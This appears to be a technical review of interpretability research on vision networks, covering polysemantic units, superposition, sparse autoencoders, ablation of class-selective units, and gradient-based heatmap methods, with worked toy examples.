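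To check the groups, they cropped each image to the part that activated the unit and passed the crop through CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. A good split has large distances between lists from different groups and small distances between lists from the same group. By this standard, grouping by contributions worked better than grouping by activations.

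Estimates of the share of units that are polysemantic vary. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP descriptions to split each unit's top images into two groups, for all 2,048 units. The split made a large difference for a few hundred units, and they conclude that most units are fairly pure. However, when they picked five units at random, they judged three to be polysemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in the majority of the units they analysed. One reason estimates vary is that k-means always returns as many groups as the user specifies, whether or not the images have distinct themes, so researchers have to decide how far apart two groups must be for a unit to count as polysemantic.

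### An index calibrated against chance

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace this judgement with a statistical test. For each unit in two stages of ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, that activated the unit most and passed them through CLIP. They then used k-means to sort the patches into two to five groups, choosing the number that separated them most cleanly, and gave the groups three scores.

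The separation score, S, is the average over all patches of

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is a patch's mean distance to the others in its group and b is its mean distance to the nearest other group. The class score, Q, measures how closely the groups match the class labels of the images. The naming score, D, measures how much better CLIP matches each group to the best of 1,602 text descriptions than to the second best. For each score, they estimated from 20 randomised versions of the data what chance would produce, and expressed the difference from chance in standard deviations, z. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a value between 0 and 1, and the index is the product of the three results:

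$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

A unit that does no better than chance on any score gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

In layer4, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a randomly chosen unit had a 98.7% chance of outscoring a randomised one, compared with 94.0% in layer3, the stage before. The median unit in layer4 also outscored at least three quarters of the units in layer3. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth.

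The chance levels for both scores are doubtful. Gupta and Kumar describe the randomisation for the separation score as a random rotation of the patches' CLIP descriptions. A rotation preserves all distances between points, and the score depends only on distances, so the randomised data should score almost exactly as high as the real data. Yet they report that this score alone perfectly separated real from randomised units in layer4, so either their code did something else or the result is wrong. For the class score, they shuffled the assignment of patches to groups, which is a valid test of whether groups and classes are independent. But CLIP places pictures of the same class close together, so even a random set of patches would probably form groups that match classes better than shuffled groups do. A fairer comparison would repeat the whole procedure on patches that did not excite the unit.

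Another weakness of the comparison between layers is that class labels fit object parts better than textures, and so do the text descriptions, three quarters of which come from class names. Gupta and Kumar report that high-scoring units in layer3 tend to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. A layer3 unit that responded to two unrelated textures could therefore get a low index. The difference between layers may mean that the things a unit responds to are easier to name in deeper layers, whether or not they are less related.

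The index is also unstable. Ranking the units with 30 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated at only about 0.41 with the original, and naming scores from two versions of CLIP's text component correlated at 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar also ran a causal test on ten high-scoring units from layer4. They replaced the patch that most excited a unit in an image with another patch and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the unit's typical range. A patch from the unit's other group, or one that excited a different unit, lowered it. They take this as proof that the groups cause the unit's activity.

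The result shows that the groups are not interchangeable, but it fits poorly with the claim that the unit responds to both. Both groups come from the 50 patches that excite the unit most, so a patch from either should work as a replacement. The surroundings may explain the drop, because a value in layer4 depends on a large part of the image. A patch of foliage pasted among columns may not activate the unit the way foliage in a garden does. Testing the patches on a plain background would help separate the effect of the patch from that of its surroundings.

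### Whether "unrelated" is only a human judgement

People looking at the same unit can disagree about whether its triggers are unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues describe the triggers of unit 1506 in ResNet-50 as white spots on dark circular objects and on bird wings, which they consider fairly closely related. But Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use the same unit as an example of polysemanticity, and say that it fires for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

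Automatic measures can also make a unit that detects one feature appear to respond to unrelated things. Unit 271 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, apparently because both are triangular. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the contributions from the layer below are similar for both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a similar problem for language models, where texts that researchers count as examples of different concepts may contain the same word. A unit may also detect a single pattern that people have no word for.

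The objection is a good reason to distrust lists of labels, but it doesn't make the distinction meaningless, because researchers can also test how the network handles the triggers. They can check whether both kinds of image activate the unit through the same lower units, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether the images are related. Both kinds largely use the same lower units for unit 271, which suggests a single trigger, but not for the lipstick-and-boar unit.

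Separate routes are not enough, though, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads also reach their shared unit separately. The later layers also matter. They must separate cars from dogs again for the network to classify them, but the labels do not require them to distinguish a left-facing pug from a right-facing one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly considers a unit's later effects, defining it as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. None of the three clustering studies changed a unit's activation and measured the network's output, so by this definition they have found only candidates for polysemantic units.

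### Superposition and other causes

Olah and colleagues explain the car-and-dog units by superposition, which would let the network represent more features than it has units. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that a layer has two units, with activations u₁ and u₂, and must represent three features: cat, boat and car. A cat activates the first unit, a boat activates the second, and a car activates both. Three units in the next layer then recover the features:

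$$\text{cat} = \max(0,\ u_1 - u_2), \qquad \text{boat} = \max(0,\ u_2 - u_1), \qquad \text{car} = \max(0,\ u_1 + u_2 - 1)$$

| Image contains | u₁ | u₂ | Cat | Boat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units in the first layer are polysemantic, since one responds to cats and cars and the other to boats and cars. The next layer correctly identifies each feature if an image contains only one of them, but it wrongly detects a car when a cat and a boat appear together. Superposition uses fewer units but causes occasional errors, so it works best for features that rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues make the same point about cars and dogs.

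A layer of n units has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that lie along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly, so a large layer can represent many more features than it has units.

A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two units has to represent only two features, cats and cars. A cat gives the activations (1, 0.5) and a car gives (0.5, 1). Each unit responds to both, but the next layer can recover cats exactly by computing (4/3)(u₁ − 0.5u₂). Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute polysemanticity to this freedom to mix units. In a purely linear network, any such mixture would work equally well if the following weights compensated for it. ReLUs and similar functions act on each unit separately, which makes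 one feature per unit more likely but doesn't guarantee it. This fits the finding that random mixtures of AlexNet's conv5 units match far fewer concepts than the original units do.

Training can also produce mixed units by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with at least as many units as features. The initial random weights can push several features towards the same unit. Noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there, even though other units are free. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

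*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that demonstrating superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than it has units, using a stated method. The cat-and-car unit alone can't establish superposition. The car-and-dog circuit is more suggestive, because the network had a separate car unit and then lost it, but nobody has counted the features in that layer.

### Splitting units with a sparse autoencoder

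If features are combinations of units, a researcher can try to find the combinations directly. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large set of directions d and describing each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here b is a constant and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, measures how strongly feature i is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features. In the example with cats, boats and cars, the activations (1, 1) could mean either a car alone or a cat and a boat together. The penalty is smaller for the car because it uses one feature instead of two.

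Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network that contains the cat-and-car unit. The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as the network had units. To see what a feature responds to, Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, from near zero to the maximum.

Gorton used autoencoders to split several units into simpler features. One unit in layer conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. A unit in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. Another mixed3b unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded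 to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

This supports the view that some early units are mixtures, although the split again depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the results as examples and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that they are typical. The analysis stops at mixed3b, several layers before the cat-and-car unit, so it can't show whether that unit would split into cats and cars.

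A single feature of a sparse autoencoder may also mix several concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) explains this mathematically as a result of some concepts often occurring together in the data. Wheels and windscreens, for instance, appear together in many photographs, so an autoencoder might represent both with one direction. By that account, cats and cars are easier to separate than parts of the same object.

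### Selectivity in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how selectivity changes as vision models grow. They examined units that recur in separately trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. Their networks are all transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, and they looked only at units in the fully connected layers inside each block. The vision models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters. Because none of the networks is convolutional, the results may not carry over to AlexNet or ResNet-50.

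To find shared units, researchers generated 50,000 images with one model and passed them through another model trained for a different purpose. They computed the correlation between every unit in one model and every unit in the other, over all positions in the images. A pair counts as shared if each unit is the other's closest match. In untrained networks, the procedure found very few pairs, and their number showed no consistent trend with size.

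In trained networks, the number of shared units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many units would have about five times as many shared ones, so the fraction of units that are shared would be about a third as large.

Dravid and colleagues then tested selectivity in OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP-style models. At each model size, they compared five sets of 100 shared units with five sets of other units. They gave GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, the 20 images that most excited each unit, along with the unit's activation maps, and had it classify whether they reflected a single visual feature. In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 classified more of the shared units and fewer of the others as having a single feature.

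Like human raters, GPT-5.4 may miss a common property or accept a vague one, and it was shown only the strongest responses. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and recommend reading them as relative trends across groups of units. The widening gap between shared and other units is therefore more credible than the exact percentage at any one size. They found a similar divergence in language models by measuring whether a unit's output weights point strongly towards a few words or weakly towards many. This measure doesn't use a judge, so the trend doesn't rest on GPT-5.4 alone.

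One proposed explanation for the divergence is a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of units. Each feature r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network isolates features from one another by dividing a fixed budget among them, proportional to the number of units, N, with diminishing returns for isolating a feature further. The best allocation isolates the most important features and leaves the rest in superposition. The number of well-isolated features then grows as N^(1/β), and those already isolated become better isolated as the network grows. The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Units dominated by one important feature are the most likely to recur in another network, while mixed units differ between training runs. The model assumes that the network represents more features than it has units,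 so its good fit to the counts is not independent evidence for superposition.

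## Removing selective units and training networks without them

A unit may respond strongly to beds even if later layers don't use that response or can get the same information from other units. To find out whether a network depends on a unit, researchers ablate it, usually by setting its output to zero. If the network then misclassifies more bedrooms, either the unit's activity was helping it recognise them or the zero output itself disrupted the later layers.

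### What ablation can miss or exaggerate

Ablating units one at a time underestimates a unit's role if other units carry the same information. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits and removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer, singly and in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes, but it read those same images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

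This redundancy can be extensive. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one layer of 500 units, 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, yet the network could still classify until about 250 had been removed. Accuracy can also recover with more training. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from an important layer of VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, and trained the damaged network on the same images again. After one pass through the images, its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores) was within a percentage point of the original. Ablation therefore measures how much the trained network relies on a unit, but other units might be able to do the same job after more training.

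Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role, because zero may be an unnatural value for that unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a unit's activation u always lies between 5 and 6, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, u − 4), so its output normally lies between 1 and 2. Setting u to zero makes the second unit output 0 for every image, which never happened in training. The resulting errors may have little to do with the information in u's variation between 5 and 6. Fixing u at its mean of 5.5 would remove only that variation.

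In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing activation maps at their means did more damage than zeroing them. This may be because ReLU units are often at zero anyway, whereas no real image may produce the average map. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that raises the network's error least. Any remaining damage can't then be due to a poor choice of constant, but the search doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

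### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether networks depend most on their most selective units. They studied a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They zeroed one unit at a time, recorded how much the loss on test images rose, and compared this with the unit's mean index. (The loss is the error that training minimises, and it is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.)

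Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

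A second set of experiments suggested that networks do better on new images when they depend less on single units. As units were removed, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy from the removals than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that methods which focus on them, such as activation maximisation, could be misleading. They added that their conclusion might not hold for units that detect features, because they had measured selectivity only for classes.

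An unselective unit can be essential if it is informative only in combination with another. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two units that are either on or off. Each unit is on for half the images of either class, so both have a selectivity index of 0. For one class, the two units are always in the same state, and for the other, they are always in opposite states. Together they identify the class perfectly, but removing either one leaves the network no better than chance.

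### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They zeroed single units in AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class separately. Unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

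The arithmetic is simple. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for the C classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \Delta_c$$

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose a network recognises all 50 Monarchs, and removing one unit makes it miss them all but changes nothing else. The network makes 50 more errors in 50,000 images, so its overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. This is the largest overall drop that damage confined to one class can cause. If the network originally recognised only 40 of the Monarchs, the drop is 0.08 points. For the bed unit, the two worst-hit classes contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, roughly half of the overall drop.

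Gains in other classes can further hide the damage. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that a few classes improved slightly after most removals. In Meyes and colleagues' small digit-classification network, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

Many other units behave like the bed and waterfall units. For more than half of the conv5 units in the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point in the layers tested. But the largest drop among 365 classes will nearly always look bad, even if a removal only changes the network's answers to borderline images at random. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of the units. These removals did less damage to the worst-hit class, so the concentration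 of damage is partly a property of the individual units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt accuracy on the worst-hit class. They trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units from two other networks. This is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, but a unit's selectivity still usually fails to identify the class that depends on it most. For example, removing a bed unit may hurt accuracy on youth hostels more than on bedrooms.

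They also removed several units together, adding at each step the unit whose loss hurt a given class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. Each class thus relies more on a small group of units than on any one of them. Training affects how concentrated this reliance is. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained with dropout, switching off a random half of the conv5 units at each step, removing any one unit did much less damage. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage, but by less.

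Later studies support both sides. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) tested every unit in AlexNet's fc6 and fc7, and reports that deleting object-selective units from a fully connected layer improved classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off class-specific units in an audio model affected the corresponding classes more than switching off random units did. On music, results for some other genres improved, including country and pop. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the most face-selective 10% of the face units in a vision encoder impaired face recognition. Removing a whole group of units largely avoids the problem of redundancy, but it doesn't show what any single unit contributes.

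### Comparing units in different layers

Depth also affects the relationship between selectivity and importance. Selectivity rises with depth, and in all three of Morcos and colleagues' networks, removing early units did more damage than removing late ones. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivity indices of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points respectively. Two units in a late layer have indices of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, the more selective ones seem to matter less, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

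Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in small fully connected networks by mutual information and removed them from lowest to highest. This did more harm than removing units at random, because most of the low-ranked units were in the first layer, which supplies the second with general features. Within each layer, however, removing the most informative units generally did the most harm.

This explanation does not fully account for the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer and found that it was negative in early layers and absent in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in fully connected networks trained with it. Batch normalisation may therefore explain part of the remaining disagreement.

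### Training against selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it removes them from a network that was trained with them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification error, in which y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each class. The second contains μ_SI, the mean selectivity index, which is averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that layers with more units don't count for more. Because training minimises the loss, a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, and the effect is stronger when α is further from zero.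 With α = −1, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Average index | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no penalty | 0.35 | (51.6%) |
| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.22 | 2 points higher |
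| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, no penalty | 0.22 | (baseline) |
| ResNet20, weak penalty | about 0.09 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, α = −1 | 0.07 | small but detectable loss |
| ResNet20, strong penalty | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested. For ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% when the weight α was 5. Ordinary training already produces more selectivity than these networks need.

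The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring rotations and similar mixing. Penalised networks differed from ordinary ones more than they differed from each other, so mixing alone can't explain the change. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, combinations of units could therefore be about as class-selective as before, even though the individual units were not.

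### What "not necessary" implies

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their results don't quite support "not necessary" if that means a network can lose all selectivity without losing accuracy. ResNet18 was most accurate with an average selectivity index of 0.22, and it lost more accuracy the further the index dropped below about 0.10. ResNet20 came close to zero selectivity but lost about 2 points of accuracy.

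A unit with a low index can still be informative about class, like the one that gives 0.8 to nine classes and 0.9 to a tenth. Training could lower the index just by adding a constant to a unit's activity, which the next layer can subtract. Canonical correlation analysis ignores such constants, so the changes that Leavitt and Morcos detected must involve more than added constants. Constants could still account for part of the fall in the index.

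Meta AI (2020) made a stronger claim when it presented the findings to a wider audience. It argued that if researchers can train networks that recognise cats perfectly well without cat neurons, they shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This doesn't follow for networks trained in the ordinary way, which may still use their cat units even though the penalised network can recognise cats without any. The scene-trained AlexNet, for example, loses 23 points on youth hostels without its bed unit.

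The experiment undermines a common argument that selective units must be necessary because networks learn them. It also shows that a distributed code can be at least as accurate, so a researcher who finds a selective unit still has to test whether that network uses it. Selectivity may still affect a network's behaviour in other ways. Meta AI reports that networks with less selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but less robust to deliberately altered images.

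### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues investigated why networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. The average selectivity index rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. In the first three of the network's four stages, it then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last stage it remained high.

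The researchers saved the networks at different epochs and removed units in order of selectivity. In the first and third stages, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later. But removing random units did even more damage at every epoch, so selective units were less important than average even when they mattered most. In the last stage, close to the output, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

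Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three stages, with α = −20. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy fell and had not recovered after 60 epochs. When it began at epoch 5, accuracy was almost normal, and a further test showed that starting at epoch 1 did almost as little harm. The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty applied from the start than when it began at epoch 5. The selective units in a trained network could therefore be leftovers from a brief period when they helped it learn. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early layers first learn crude class detectors, which the later layers use as a shortcut. They base this on indirect evidence that early and late layers represent images in similar ways at first and then diverge.

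When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so "critical", their word for this early selectivity, is too strong if it means that the network can't do without it. Rewarding selectivity during the same period also harmed training, so the first epoch may be sensitive to any strong interference. The penalty was strong. At α = −20, an average index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000, or 6.9). Applying an equally strong but unrelated penalty during the first epoch would help show whether selectivity itself matters.

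The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch of training images. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same with their usual batches of 256, a typical batch would contain images from about 226 of the 1,000 classes, and about 200 of those classes would have only one image. The highest "class mean" would then usually be the response to a single photograph. The penalty would discourage any unit that responds much more strongly to one photograph than to the others, even if it detects a rare texture unrelated to class. Selectivity measured on all 50,000 validation images also fell, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reducing class selectivity from the effect of suppressing strong responses to single photographs.

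There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *IRIS* (2026), which followed a large vision transformer through training but measured selectivity for edge orientation rather than class. The model's early layers, which were the most selective for orientation, reached their final level of selectivity very early in training, while the later layers lost selectivity gradually over many epochs.

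## How heatmaps are computed for a class and for a hidden unit

Ablation measures what a unit does for the output, but it leaves open which pixels the unit drew on. Heatmaps address that question, but the methods differ in what a pixel's score means. A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to work through each method by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2), \quad A = h_1 - h_2, \quad B = 3h_1 - 4h_2$$

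A and B are the scores for two classes. For the image (x₁, x₂) = (1, 2), the hidden units take the values 3 and 2, and both scores equal 1. While both units are active, the formulas simplify to A = x₁ and B = 3x₁ − x₂. Increasing the second pixel therefore lowers B but doesn't change A, because its effects on A through the two hidden units cancel.

### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made gradient maps for class scores. Near a given image I₀, they approximate the score of class c by a linear function:

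$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour, and the map shows the largest of the three absolute values. In the two-pixel network, w is (1, 0) for A and (3, −1) for B. The 3 is the sensitivity of B's score to the first pixel, not the amount that pixel contributed to the score, which is only 1 in total.

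Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score, not the probability after the softmax, because a class can become more probable just because the other scores fall. They give this reason when they synthesise images for a class, but it applies to heatmaps too. When scores A and B are both 1, each class has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of A's probability is (−0.5, 0.25). Raising x₁ raises score A, but it raises score B three times as fast, so class A becomes less probable. The first pixel is therefore positive in the map for the score and negative in the map for the probability.

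Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They average the gradient map M over n copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged both by eye, since there was no correct map to compare with. In the two-pixel network, slight noise changes nothing, because both units stay active and every copy has the same gradient. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 sometimes switches a unit off, and averaging many copies gives the maps (0.98, 0.01) and (2.95, −0.96). Each value in these maps is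 the average sensitivity to that pixel over images near the original.

Papers disagree about whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a finding by Seo and colleagues that it does not. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the average of the signed gradients equals, in expectation, the gradient of a blurred version of the score. This result doesn't hold for the paper's own SmoothGrad formula, which takes absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the noisy copies and −1 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 1. A paper that reports SmoothGrad maps needs to state which version it used.

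### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduces DeconvNet, a method designed for hidden units. The method runs an image through the network, keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and sends the remaining value back towards the pixels. Along the way, it reverses each max-pooling step by returning the value to the position of the maximum. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse. The result resembles a small piece of the original image.

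Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two ReLU rules in guided backpropagation. They needed a method for a network without max pooling, where DeconvNet gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers. In the table, R is the signal that reaches a ReLU from the layers above.

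| Method | When a ReLU passes R down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | if the unit is active |
| DeconvNet | if R is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | if the unit is active and R is positive |

For class A, the signal is 1 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. Guided backpropagation discards the −1, so only h₁ contributes to the map, which is (1, 1). For class B, the signals are 3 and −4, and the map is (3, 3). The two maps are identical once scaled to the same maximum brightness. In both, the second pixel is as bright as the first, even though the second pixel has no effect on A and lowers B.

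DeconvNet gives the same maps here because both hidden units are active. Its map would differ if the score were h₁ + h₂ and the image were (1, −0.5), because h₂ would be inactive. (Negative inputs are common because researchers often subtract the average image first.) The gradient and guided backpropagation would both give (1, 1), but DeconvNet would give (1, 2) because it also sends a signal through h₂. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as passing signals only through active ReLUs, which is right for guided backpropagation but not for DeconvNet.

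Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient, so a bright pixel needs another interpretation. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, in a variant of guided backpropagation, a pixel is prominent only if it has a path to the output on which every ReLU unit is active and every partial derivative is positive. The second pixel has such a path to each score through h₁. The method doesn't subtract the effect of the pixel's opposing path through h₂, so a bright pixel may have no net effect on the score, or a negative one.

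*Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. The two-pixel network is an extreme case, because only one hidden unit still sends a signal after the negative signals are removed, so the two maps can differ only in scale. In a large network, different classes put positive weights on different units, so their maps can differ more.

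### Dividing the score among the pixels

To estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score, the simplest method multiplies its gradient by its value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The maps are then (1, 0) for A and (3, −2) for B. Each map adds up to the score of 1. For B, the first pixel adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 2. The sum is exact here because the network's units add no constants (biases) to their weighted sums. Most networks have biases, which generally leave part of the score not assigned to any pixel.

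Gradient times input can also miss a pixel that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit for raising f from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x:

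$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. For a network, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The values always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

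For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black baseline. In the two-pixel network, this again gives the maps (1, 0) and (3, −2), because the gradient is constant along the line. If white has the value 2, a white baseline of (2, 2) has a B score of 4, and B's map becomes (−3, 0). The second pixel gets 0 because it is already white. For the same reason, a black baseline cannot highlight a black pixel, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows on ImageNet photographs. That paper avoids the problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from a set of images. Each value in the map is a share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

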